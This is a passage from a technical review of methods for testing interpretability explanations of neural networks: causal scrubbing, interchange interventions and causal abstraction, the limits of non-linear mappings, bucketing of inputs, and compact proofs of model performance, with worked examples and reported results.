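Resampling can still put the network in unfamiliar states. Each replaced activation is realistic by itself, but the combination may be one that no real input would produce. In the most detailed test that Redwood reports, the network computes one answer from pieces of up to 51 different inputs.

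### The bracket checker

That test concerned a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it has opened. For example, "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. The team had already studied this network by hand, and Redwood tested three claims about it:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the numbers are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 reports whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative.
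2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only the position of the first bracket. Head 0.0 has written the overall proportion of opening brackets there.
3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and all that matters at each one is whether the nesting depth, counted from the right, is negative.

The score is the share of performance that survives scrubbing:

recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

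For the baseline, the team shuffled the correct answers among the strings, so that the network's outputs had nothing to do with them.

| Test | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because every added claim permits more swaps. Redwood concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but missed some routes or misidentified some features.

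These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573. By the formula above, it would recover 87%, well above the figure for the three claims together. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling its answers produces confident errors and an enormous baseline loss, which inflates the percentages.

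One of the researchers later agreed that the team should have reported this comparison, but argued that a scrubbed network is still overconfident and that adjusting its confidence would probably lower the loss a lot. The accuracy figures partly support this. Under all three claims, the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

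### Repairing the induction claim

The second test used the three-step claim about how heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 complete "Dursley". Redwood evaluated it on web text, at tokens where induction often helps. This time, the team set the baseline by running only the two induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The claim recovered just 35% of that gap.

Testing the parts separately showed where the trouble was. The claim that values come only from the token's own embedding recovered 90%. The claim that keys come only from the previous-token head recovered 79%, and the claim that queries come only from the embedding recovered 51%. The team then revised the explanation step by step:

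| Version of the explanation | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The original three steps | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Keys and queries can also use information from the last three tokens | 76% |
| For keys and queries, the previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token run without any scrubbing | 91% |
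| Instead of that change, the queries treat the three repeat-attending heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The last version recovers less than the previous one, but the team preferred it because it makes a more specific claim about the first layer. According to Redwood, reaching an explanation this precise would have been much harder with ad hoc tests.

The repaired explanation still includes the original route, so the simple claim was more incomplete than wrong. We could not have learned that from the 35% figure alone. We also can't conclude that the induction explanation, at 86%, is better than the bracket explanation, at 72%, because the percentages have different baselines.

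### Wrong explanations that pass

A low score means the explanation is wrong or leaves something out. A high score is harder to interpret, because the test can miss several kinds of mistakes.

If two features always have the same value in the dataset, they allow the same swaps, so an explanation can name the wrong one without scoring any worse. Strong correlation has nearly the same effect. An early version of the first bracket claim omitted the check for an opening bracket at the start, and it recovered 88% by itself. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but nothing about the 88% suggested that a check was missing.

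The dataset also limits which swaps the program can make. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the program can't test a claim about such texts. Swaps also require exact equality, so if a component encodes a proportion, the program can't swap two inputs whose proportions are only close. Redwood experimented with a version in which some swaps are more likely than others, but had not decided how to combine two explanations of that form.

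Inhibiting components, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, can hide the fact that an explanation has left something out. Suppose the right name leads by 4 logits. One mechanism contributes 4, a second contributes 1, and inhibiting heads subtract 1. An explanation that names only the first mechanism treats the other two as irrelevant. Scrubbing them removes the +1 and the −1, so the lead is still 4 and the explanation looks complete.

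Scrubbing can even improve a network by making its errors less correlated. For example, two components might add noise to a prediction, either both +1 or both −1. Their combined error is always +2 or −2, so the squared error is 4. If the program draws the two values from separate inputs, they cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. That gain can offset the error caused by a real omission elsewhere in the explanation.

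The test can also be slow, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if an explanation has ten layers of two nodes each, and every node feeds both nodes of the next layer, it has 2^10 = 1,024 paths. Each further layer doubles the number.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023) looked for further failures using small computations they built themselves, so they knew the right explanation. The method did well in their first experiment, where the computation added four digits in a fixed order. They tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order. Explanations equivalent to the true order had an error of about zero, and the error grew as more of the order was wrong.

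They then showed that the test can't check how a single node computes its output. If an explanation describes part of a network only as "sorting the list", it passes whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. A reader may picture the most familiar algorithm and think the test has confirmed it. One commenter on the post noted that the test could tell two algorithms apart if the explanation divided the sorting into several nodes.

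A more serious failure is cancellation, in which the explanation gets the inputs and outputs wrong and still passes. In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always +1 or −1. The network adds them correctly but then adds a further 2, so its error is always 2. The explanation wrongly claims that the last number is irrelevant, and the program therefore replaces it at random:

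| Last number in the list | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is still 2 and the explanation recovers 100%. Shuffled answers would give an error of 6, so the network is much better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples, which would have exposed the mistake here. They also advise caution with networks that perform poorly, because a wrong explanation can then more easily improve some answers while making others worse.

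Some commenters on the post wanted a more direct solution: comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's outputs, instead of comparing their average losses. The reply was that researchers often want to explain why a network does well on average, and that an explanation shouldn't score worse for failing to reproduce random noise. The counterargument was that a component can change the outputs without changing the average loss, and may then matter a great deal on new data. This objection is strong if the explanation is meant to predict behaviour in new situations.

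### Letting an adversary add details

Redwood attributes the problems with inhibiting components and noise to explanations that are not specific enough, and proposes an adversarial test to fix them. An adversary may add any detail to the explanation, and the added detail rules out some of the swaps. If an addition changes the score substantially, the original explanation left out something important. In the example with the inhibiting heads, the adversary would add those heads to the explanation. They would again subtract 1, and the lead would fall from 4 to 3. This 25% drop would reveal the missing mechanism.

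This would not expose the cancellation in the sum. If the adversary adds that the last number matters, the program stops replacing it, and the average error is 2 as before. Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, suggested in the discussion of the pitfalls instead choosing the permitted swaps that make an explanation look worst. Always replacing the last number with +1, for instance, gives errors of 2 and 4, or 3 on average. The post's authors agreed that looking at the worst case would avoid their cancellation examples, but suspected that it would be less informative about *how* wrong an explanation is.

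The repair is incomplete. The team did not know how to combine the two sides' explanations when those explanations divide the network into incompatible parts. An explanation that survives one adversary may fail against a better one. Redwood accepts this and treats explanations of networks as arguments that, unlike mathematical proofs, further arguments can overturn.

### What a middling score means

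A few months after publication, one of the authors commented on Redwood's post that their biggest regret was thinking they could interpret the scores, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A middling score could mean that the explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but omitted minor factors. Scores around 95% would have been reassuring, according to a follow-up comment, but the actual scores left it unclear whether the explanations were good enough for any safety purpose. The author proposed using the score to find explanations and judging them by whether they help with practical tasks.

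In a later retrospective, Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he saw its main contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. Induction heads turned out to be less simple than many people had claimed, and the results on the indirect-object circuit were mediocre. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. He thought few researchers adopted the method because it was a nuisance to implement and made their explanations look bad, and because the field paid little attention to whether explanations were faithful.

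Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition network, welcomed the method but worried in another comment that it is too strict about what counts as a circuit. One of the method's authors rejected this criticism in the discussion of the pitfalls. The test derives its prediction from the explanation, so if the network has the claimed structure, it is hard to see how the swaps could hurt its performance.

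That reply works for explanations meant to be complete. But someone might claim only that heads 1.5 and 1.6 find repeated tokens with the help of head 0.0, without denying that other heads contribute. Causal scrubbing treats everything outside the explanation as irrelevant, so it tests a stronger claim than theirs. The score of 35% is good evidence against the stronger claim, but it does not settle whether the weaker one is true.

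Some explanations have passed tests of this kind. In a reply to Shlegeris, another researcher reported that the modular addition explanation held up well when tested with a hand-built version of causal scrubbing. The researcher also mentioned two people who used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, the automated circuit search, as an ACDC co-author confirmed. However, these successes involve small networks, which fits Shlegeris's view that the difficulty lies in larger ones.

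### Circuits in sparse networks

One possible response is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each neuron with few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

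To validate a circuit, Gao and colleagues fixed each activation outside it at its average over the training data and confirmed that the model could still do the task. Disabling the circuit itself severely damaged performance. They were largely inspired by causal scrubbing, but acknowledge that their circuits do not meet its standard for either kind of swap. If activations with the same interpretation are interchangeable, each one should be replaceable with one of just two values, for "present" and "absent". This worked on some tasks but not on others. Replacing irrelevant activations with values from other inputs was also a much harder test to pass than replacing them with averages.

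They nevertheless defend mean ablation against Redwood's three objections. They argue that unfamiliar states matter only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that such states should usually make the circuit perform worse. Unpredictable effects are therefore more likely to make a circuit look bad than good. Disabling the circuit addresses the lost variation by checking that the important parts are inside it.

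This defence is hard to reconcile with their own early results. If the nodes outside the circuit were irrelevant, replacing their values with real values from other inputs should have done no more harm than replacing them with averages. Variation in those nodes probably interferes with the circuit, and averaging removes the interference, which makes the circuit look better than it is. However, resampling may exaggerate the problem, since it mixes values from inputs that don't belong together. The check with the disabled circuit shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that everything else is irrelevant.

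Gao and colleagues have a stronger argument against activation patching, which can miss whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the variable's name is the same in both prompts. Replacing activations with their average over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit must include the part that copies it. Even so, they believe full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

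A small circuit still needs a person to interpret it. The team interpreted three circuits that looked simple, taking about one researcher-day for each. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake, even with the whole network intact. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, although the team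 had derived the attack from a sparse model.

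## Swapping internal values: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact. We can also make a swap that should change the output, predict the new output, and check whether the network produces it. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and various co-authors have developed this test since 2020. They write the explanation as a small algorithm and run it alongside the network. The algorithm explains the network if swapping an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching value in the network leads to the same output.

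### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes x + y first and then adds z. The hypothesis is that one group of neurons (location 1) stores x + y and another (location 2) stores z.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, it works as follows:

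1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that x + y is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but put 9 in place of 1 + 2. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at location 1.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite location 1 with the recorded activations. The output should again be 12.

Without the swap, the network outputs 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so 12 is a specific prediction that could easily fail. Suppose that location 1 really stores only x, and location 2 stores y + z. This network also adds every triple correctly, so we could not detect the difference from its ordinary outputs. But the swap now gives 4 + (2 + 3) = 9, and the hypothesis fails. Here are four swaps into the base (1, 2, 3):

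| Source | Algorithm | Network that stores x + y | Network that stores only x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (0, 3, 9) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| (7, 2, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (5, 2, 8) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried).

In the table, the first network scores 100% and the second scores 50%. The second network passes only when the source and the base have the same middle digit, so it would score 10% over all pairs of inputs. The score therefore depends on which pairs the researcher tries. If every source were identical to its base, IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention.

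When an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a separate part of the network, and intervening on that part has the same effect as intervening on the step. In the addition example, we could establish this by showing that every possible swap at both locations has the predicted effect. This is a much stricter test than probing, which only requires that a value can be read from the activations. In a case study on BERT, Geiger and colleagues looked for the logical relation between two noun phrases. Probes could read the relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

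### Finding directions by training

In the example we knew where to look. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, name two limitations of the early method: researchers had to search by brute force for the matching locations, and they had to assume that each value has its own set of neurons. The second assumption often fails. Suppose an adding network has two neurons, one holding (x + y) + z and the other (x + y) − z, and its output is the value of the first. With the same base and source as before, the neurons hold (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source:

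| What we swap | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 0) | 6 |
| First neuron | (15, 0) | 15 |
| Second neuron | (6, 3) | 6 |
| Both neurons | (15, 3) | 15 |
| The direction midway between them | (12, 6) | 12 |

Swapping whole neurons never gives 12, whichever neurons we choose. The sum x + y lies along the direction midway between the two neurons, and swapping the activation along that direction adds 6 to each neuron.

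Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used in GPT-2 Small, finds such directions by gradient descent. It rotates the activation vector with a matrix, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons. It copies a fixed number of these coordinates from the source run into the base run, undoes the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, and repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

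The search makes the test practical for large networks, but it optimizes for directions that make the explanation succeed, and these can be inactive, like the one Makelov and colleagues found. A high IIA after training is therefore weaker evidence that the network normally uses those directions.

### One framework for many methods

In *Causal Abstraction* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that most methods in the field test a claim of this kind and differ mainly in the algorithm and the interventions. Their list includes activation patching, causal tracing, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and steering (changing activations to control a model's behaviour).

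Circuit analysis, for example, corresponds to an algorithm with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether everything outside the circuit is ablated. The claim is that the behaviour stays the same when the switch is on. The algorithm has no variable for information inside the circuit, so circuit scores cannot test the roles of the components. Causal scrubbing falls into the same category because it uses the algorithm only to choose the swaps and never intervenes on it.

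The framework also includes a general formula for partial success with three settings: how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the distances. IIA scores each swap as 1 or 0 and averages the scores. The logit difference that a circuit recovers uses the same formula with different settings. Geiger and colleagues think the right settings depend on the purpose, since some inputs may matter more for safety than others. The framework therefore shows exactly why two scores are not comparable, but it does not convert one into the other.

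### Differences from causal scrubbing

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some explanations that the other rejects.

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Should the output change? | Yes, whenever the algorithm's output does | No |
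| How many swaps happen at once? | One in early papers, several in later ones | As many as the explanation permits |
| Are paths separated? | No, a component has one activation per run | Yes, it can have a different activation for each path to the output |

The first difference lets interchange interventions catch errors that causal scrubbing misses. For the base (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing would replace location 1 only with activations from inputs whose first two digits also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). Suppose an explanation wrongly claims that both locations store all three digits. No two different inputs are equivalent under this explanation, so causal scrubbing swaps nothing and the explanation passes. It fails under an interchange intervention. If we replace location 1 with its activation from (4, 5, 6), the explanation predicts 15 or 6, depending on which location it uses for the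 output, but the network outputs 12 because location 1 stores x + y.

When a network contains redundant parts, swapping several components together can reveal errors that single swaps miss. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, five identical components each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the majority decides. Suppose we wrongly explain the network as having two components that check only for "at least 5", two that check only for "at most 10", and one that checks for both, with the output True if at least four checks succeed. This explanation passes every single swap because the other four components outvote the one we change. But if we use 7 as the base and 3 as the source, and swap both of the supposed "at least 5" components, the explanation predicts False because only three checks succeed. The network still outputs True by three votes to two.

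Causal scrubbing is stricter because it separates the paths. In the Dursley example, it can give heads 1.5 and 1.6 the output of head 0.0 on two different texts in the same run, which an ordinary swap cannot do. However, its running time can be exponential, whereas a single interchange intervention takes time proportional to the size of the explanation.

IIA checks each output separately, so errors cannot cancel out as they can in causal scrubbing. However, both methods compare only final outputs. If a network always gives the same answer, any algorithm that ends with that answer will score 100%, whatever its intermediate steps.

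### When the mapping can be anything

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping between activations and the algorithm's values. *Causal Abstraction* defends this freedom on the grounds that a restriction to linear directions might exclude meaningful structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the freedom makes the criterion empty. If the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, then *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network, under five assumptions:

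1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

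The addition network shows roughly how the proof works. It has 1,000 possible inputs, and by the second assumption each has its own activation. A sufficiently complex mapping can therefore translate the activation for (1, 2, 3) into "a sum of 3, plus everything else about (1, 2, 3)". Swapping in a sum of 9 creates a combination that no real input produces, so the mapping can translate it back into any activation, including one that makes the network output 12. Such an activation exists by the third assumption. The network then gives the output the algorithm predicts, but only because the mapping was built to make it do so, and the swap is no evidence of how the network adds. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

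A proof that such a mapping exists does not show that training would find it, so they also ran experiments. They trained a reversible neural network as the mapping, in place of a rotation. The first task was to compare two pairs of vectors and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. With the most complex mapping, a small network with *random weights* scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. The second task was to identify indirect objects, using an algorithm with a single intermediate value for the order of the names. Untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached 100%. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because they fail its fifth assumption. The problem is therefore worse in practice than the theorem implies.

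A third experiment used networks whose algorithm the team knew. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The team trained one network to use each formula and then tested both explanations on both networks. In the second layer, the scores were approximately these:

| Network trained to use | Explanation tested | Linear mapping | Complex mapping |
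|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same formula | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | The same formula | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

The linear mapping identifies the right explanation in both networks, and the complex one can't tell them apart.

These results support the most obvious reply, which is to allow only linear mappings. So do results from the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the indirect-object task at around step 3,000 of training. The linear score rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most complex mapping scored close to 100% from the start. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Researchers have also found information that networks store non-linearly, which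 a linear mapping could miss. And a method that assumes linear storage can't test whether storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear mappings if they have reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do that. Earlier researchers debated how complex a probe should be without resolving the same problem.

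Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused the names from training. When the team used different names for training and testing, even the complex mapping failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear mapping did reasonably well. This is a strong reply for that task, because it separates the trained network from the untrained one without assuming linearity. It isn't a complete solution, though, because in the task with pairs of vectors, the test inputs were new random vectors and the untrained network still scored over 80%. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that prevents memorisation from succeeding, and choosing them takes some understanding of the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of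 the network is a simpler precaution.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

Even with a linear mapping and a good test set, the result is often an intermediate score, which could mean that the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong on some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose to replace the average with the set of inputs on which the explanation holds. Their method has four steps:

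1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find the best available match between the algorithm's values and the network's activations, for example by distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for a large set in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They call such a set a bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and see what distinguishes the buckets.

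Early work on the test already used this idea. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) searched for sets of inputs on which BERT behaved like their algorithm. The 2021 case study included the same kind of search, with a million swaps among 1,000 examples. The classifier is new, and so is using the buckets to improve the explanation.

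In the adding network that stores only x, swaps succeed between inputs with the same middle digit, so the method would sort the 1,000 inputs into ten buckets of 100, one for each value of y. These buckets are more useful than an IIA of 10% because they show that y is the digit the explanation misplaces. The example also shows that a wrong explanation can have an IIA of 100% within every bucket.

Li and colleagues used this kind of clue to work out how a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small computes "(A and B) or C". They started with a location that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. A location that stored only C would score about 81% on random pairs of inputs, so the score alone could not show whether the location stored the final answer or only C. In the main bucket, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was just C. This suggested treating "A and B" as a separate step. A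 second round, on an earlier location, separated A from B. The two rounds showed that the model does not use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

The second test concerned how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct keeps track of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The proposed explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Earlier researchers had found by hand that the explanation fails in the middle of the list, and the swaps revealed the same pattern. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features of the model's activations.

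The third result needs more caution. The team looked for the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B stores the language of a city, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. Almost all the cities in each bucket shared a language, either English or Spanish, and IIA within the buckets was around 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions capture a few coarse clusters and do not represent language in general. But the 98% is not evidence even for the clusters, because most of the swaps behind it were between cities that share a language. Those swaps should change nothing, so a direction unrelated to language would also pass. The 2021 study partly guarded against this problem by requiring each set to include at least one swap that should change the output.

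## Accuracy against length: compact proofs and explanatory virtues

A complete record of a network's calculations would pass nearly every test described so far. For example, making the same swap of values in the network and in an exact copy always gives matching outputs. The minimality criterion for circuits would rule out idle components, but not a weight-by-weight description of the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output on a particular input. It is a poor explanation mainly because it is as long as the calculation, so ruling it out requires a criterion that takes length into account.

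### Turning an explanation into a proof

If we understand a network, we should be able to establish how well it performs without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into a test. They use the explanation to write a program C that reads the network's weights and returns a number b. They also prove mathematically that, whatever the weights,

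b = C(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

Together, the mathematical argument and the record of the program's run form a proof that the network's accuracy is at least b. Gross and colleagues score the proof by its tightness, which is b divided by the true accuracy, and its length, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program's run.

We can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without explaining how the network works. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid bound with almost no computation, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation is good to the extent that it allows a better combination of tightness and length than we could get without it.

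Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program must use the worst case. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 4 logits, and an unexplained component could change the lead by at most 1. The lead is then at least 3, and the program counts the input as correct. If the component could change the lead by 5, the program counts the input as an error, even though the network may get it right. Gross and colleagues describe this as ablation with the most damaging values instead of zeros, averages or resampled ones. A wrong explanation therefore can't benefit from lucky cancellation, as it can in causal scrubbing, and can only loosen the bound.

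### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. Copying works for numbers above about 6, and only about 1 input in 7,000 has all four numbers below that range. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the route from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

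The team wrote 102 programs that use different amounts of this explanation. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks:

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate routes through the network, and the unimportance of order | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the steady rise of attention with the size of the number | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
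| Sub-cubic, simplified | Also simple approximations of the attention scores and the direct route | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Quadratic | The same, without multiplying out some large matrices | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof avoids most of the computation by testing fewer inputs. Take the input (12, 40, 3, 25). The network answers at the last position, where the head's output is an attention-weighted average of what it copies from each number. The combined influence of 12 and 3 is therefore a mixture of their separate influences. If the network is right when 12 is the only number besides 40 and 25, and also right when 3 is, it must be right on the original input. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves a few hundred thousand cases.

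The sub-cubic proofs check pairs of numbers instead of triples. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program treats each of them as the one that would most harm the model's answer. This takes less computation but gives a more pessimistic bound on accuracy.

How pessimistic the proven accuracy bound is depends on skill in writing proofs as well as on the explanation. Suppose a program must find the smallest possible value of f + g, where both depend on a number y. When y is 0, f is 5 and g is about 0. When y is 1, f is 1 and g is about 4. The sum is always about 5, but minimizing f and g separately gives about 1, because it combines f at y = 1 with g at y = 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the part of g that depends only on y into f before minimizing. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof would establish an accuracy of only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

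The results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. Gross and colleagues estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves to be measured, and found about 2^30 for brute force and between 2^12 and 2^14 for the other proofs. They also found that, among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variance in tightness.

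### Why small errors loosen the bound

The direct route hardly affects what these networks do. Yet when the team approximated it in the most obvious way and bounded the error crudely, the accuracy they could prove dropped to 0.0003%. A better bound on the same error raised it to 63%.

The attention scores cause a similar problem. They come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is a very simple matrix plus a small remainder. In the real network, the remainders stay small when multiplied together. But unless we know why, we have to assume they might reinforce each other at every step. The bound on the error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof establishes nothing.

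Suppose, for example, that 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1. In the worst case they lower it by 10, but if their signs are random, they typically change it by about 1. A network with a lead of 4 before these terms would then almost always be right, but we could not prove it without computing them.

More layers mean more remainders to multiply. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise does not build up. If so, even a perfect understanding of the rest of the network would not give a short proof. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

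### Two explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs have also been the judge in a real dispute, the one over the permutation networks. There are 120 ways to reorder five items, and applying one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. Addition modulo 113 is another example. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to name the result of applying y first and then x, which we can write as xy. Its one hidden layer produces a logit for every possible answer z:

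logit(z) = bias(z) + the sum over all neurons of u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y)).

Here l, r and u are numbers that each neuron has learned for every permutation, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm from modular addition. It is possible to represent every element of a group by a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. In their account, the network works as follows:

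1. It converts x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, the output weights multiply ρ(xy) by the matrix that undoes z, and add up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when the two cancel exactly, which happens when z is the right answer.

The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is a single number that records whether a permutation is made of an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, the "standard" representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Removing ρ(xy), the standard representation's matrix for the product xy, from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing. Replacing the neurons with the predicted matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

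Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, noticed instead that the numbers l(x) and r(y) take only a few distinct values. Suppose y moves item 5 to place p, and x moves whatever is in place q to place 1. Then xy moves item 5 to place 1 exactly when p = q. In their example of a neuron, the values are these:

| Place (p or q) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
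| r(y), which depends on p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| l(x), which depends on q | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel when p = q. If p is 4 and q is 2, their sum is 4, and the neuron signals that item 5 does not end up in place 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. There are 25 item-place combinations, and ruling out enough of them identifies the answer. The 24 permutations that move item 5 to the same place form a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

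Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. They also reported that it took extensive effort to understand why their conclusions differed from those of Chughtai and colleagues.

### A proof as the judge

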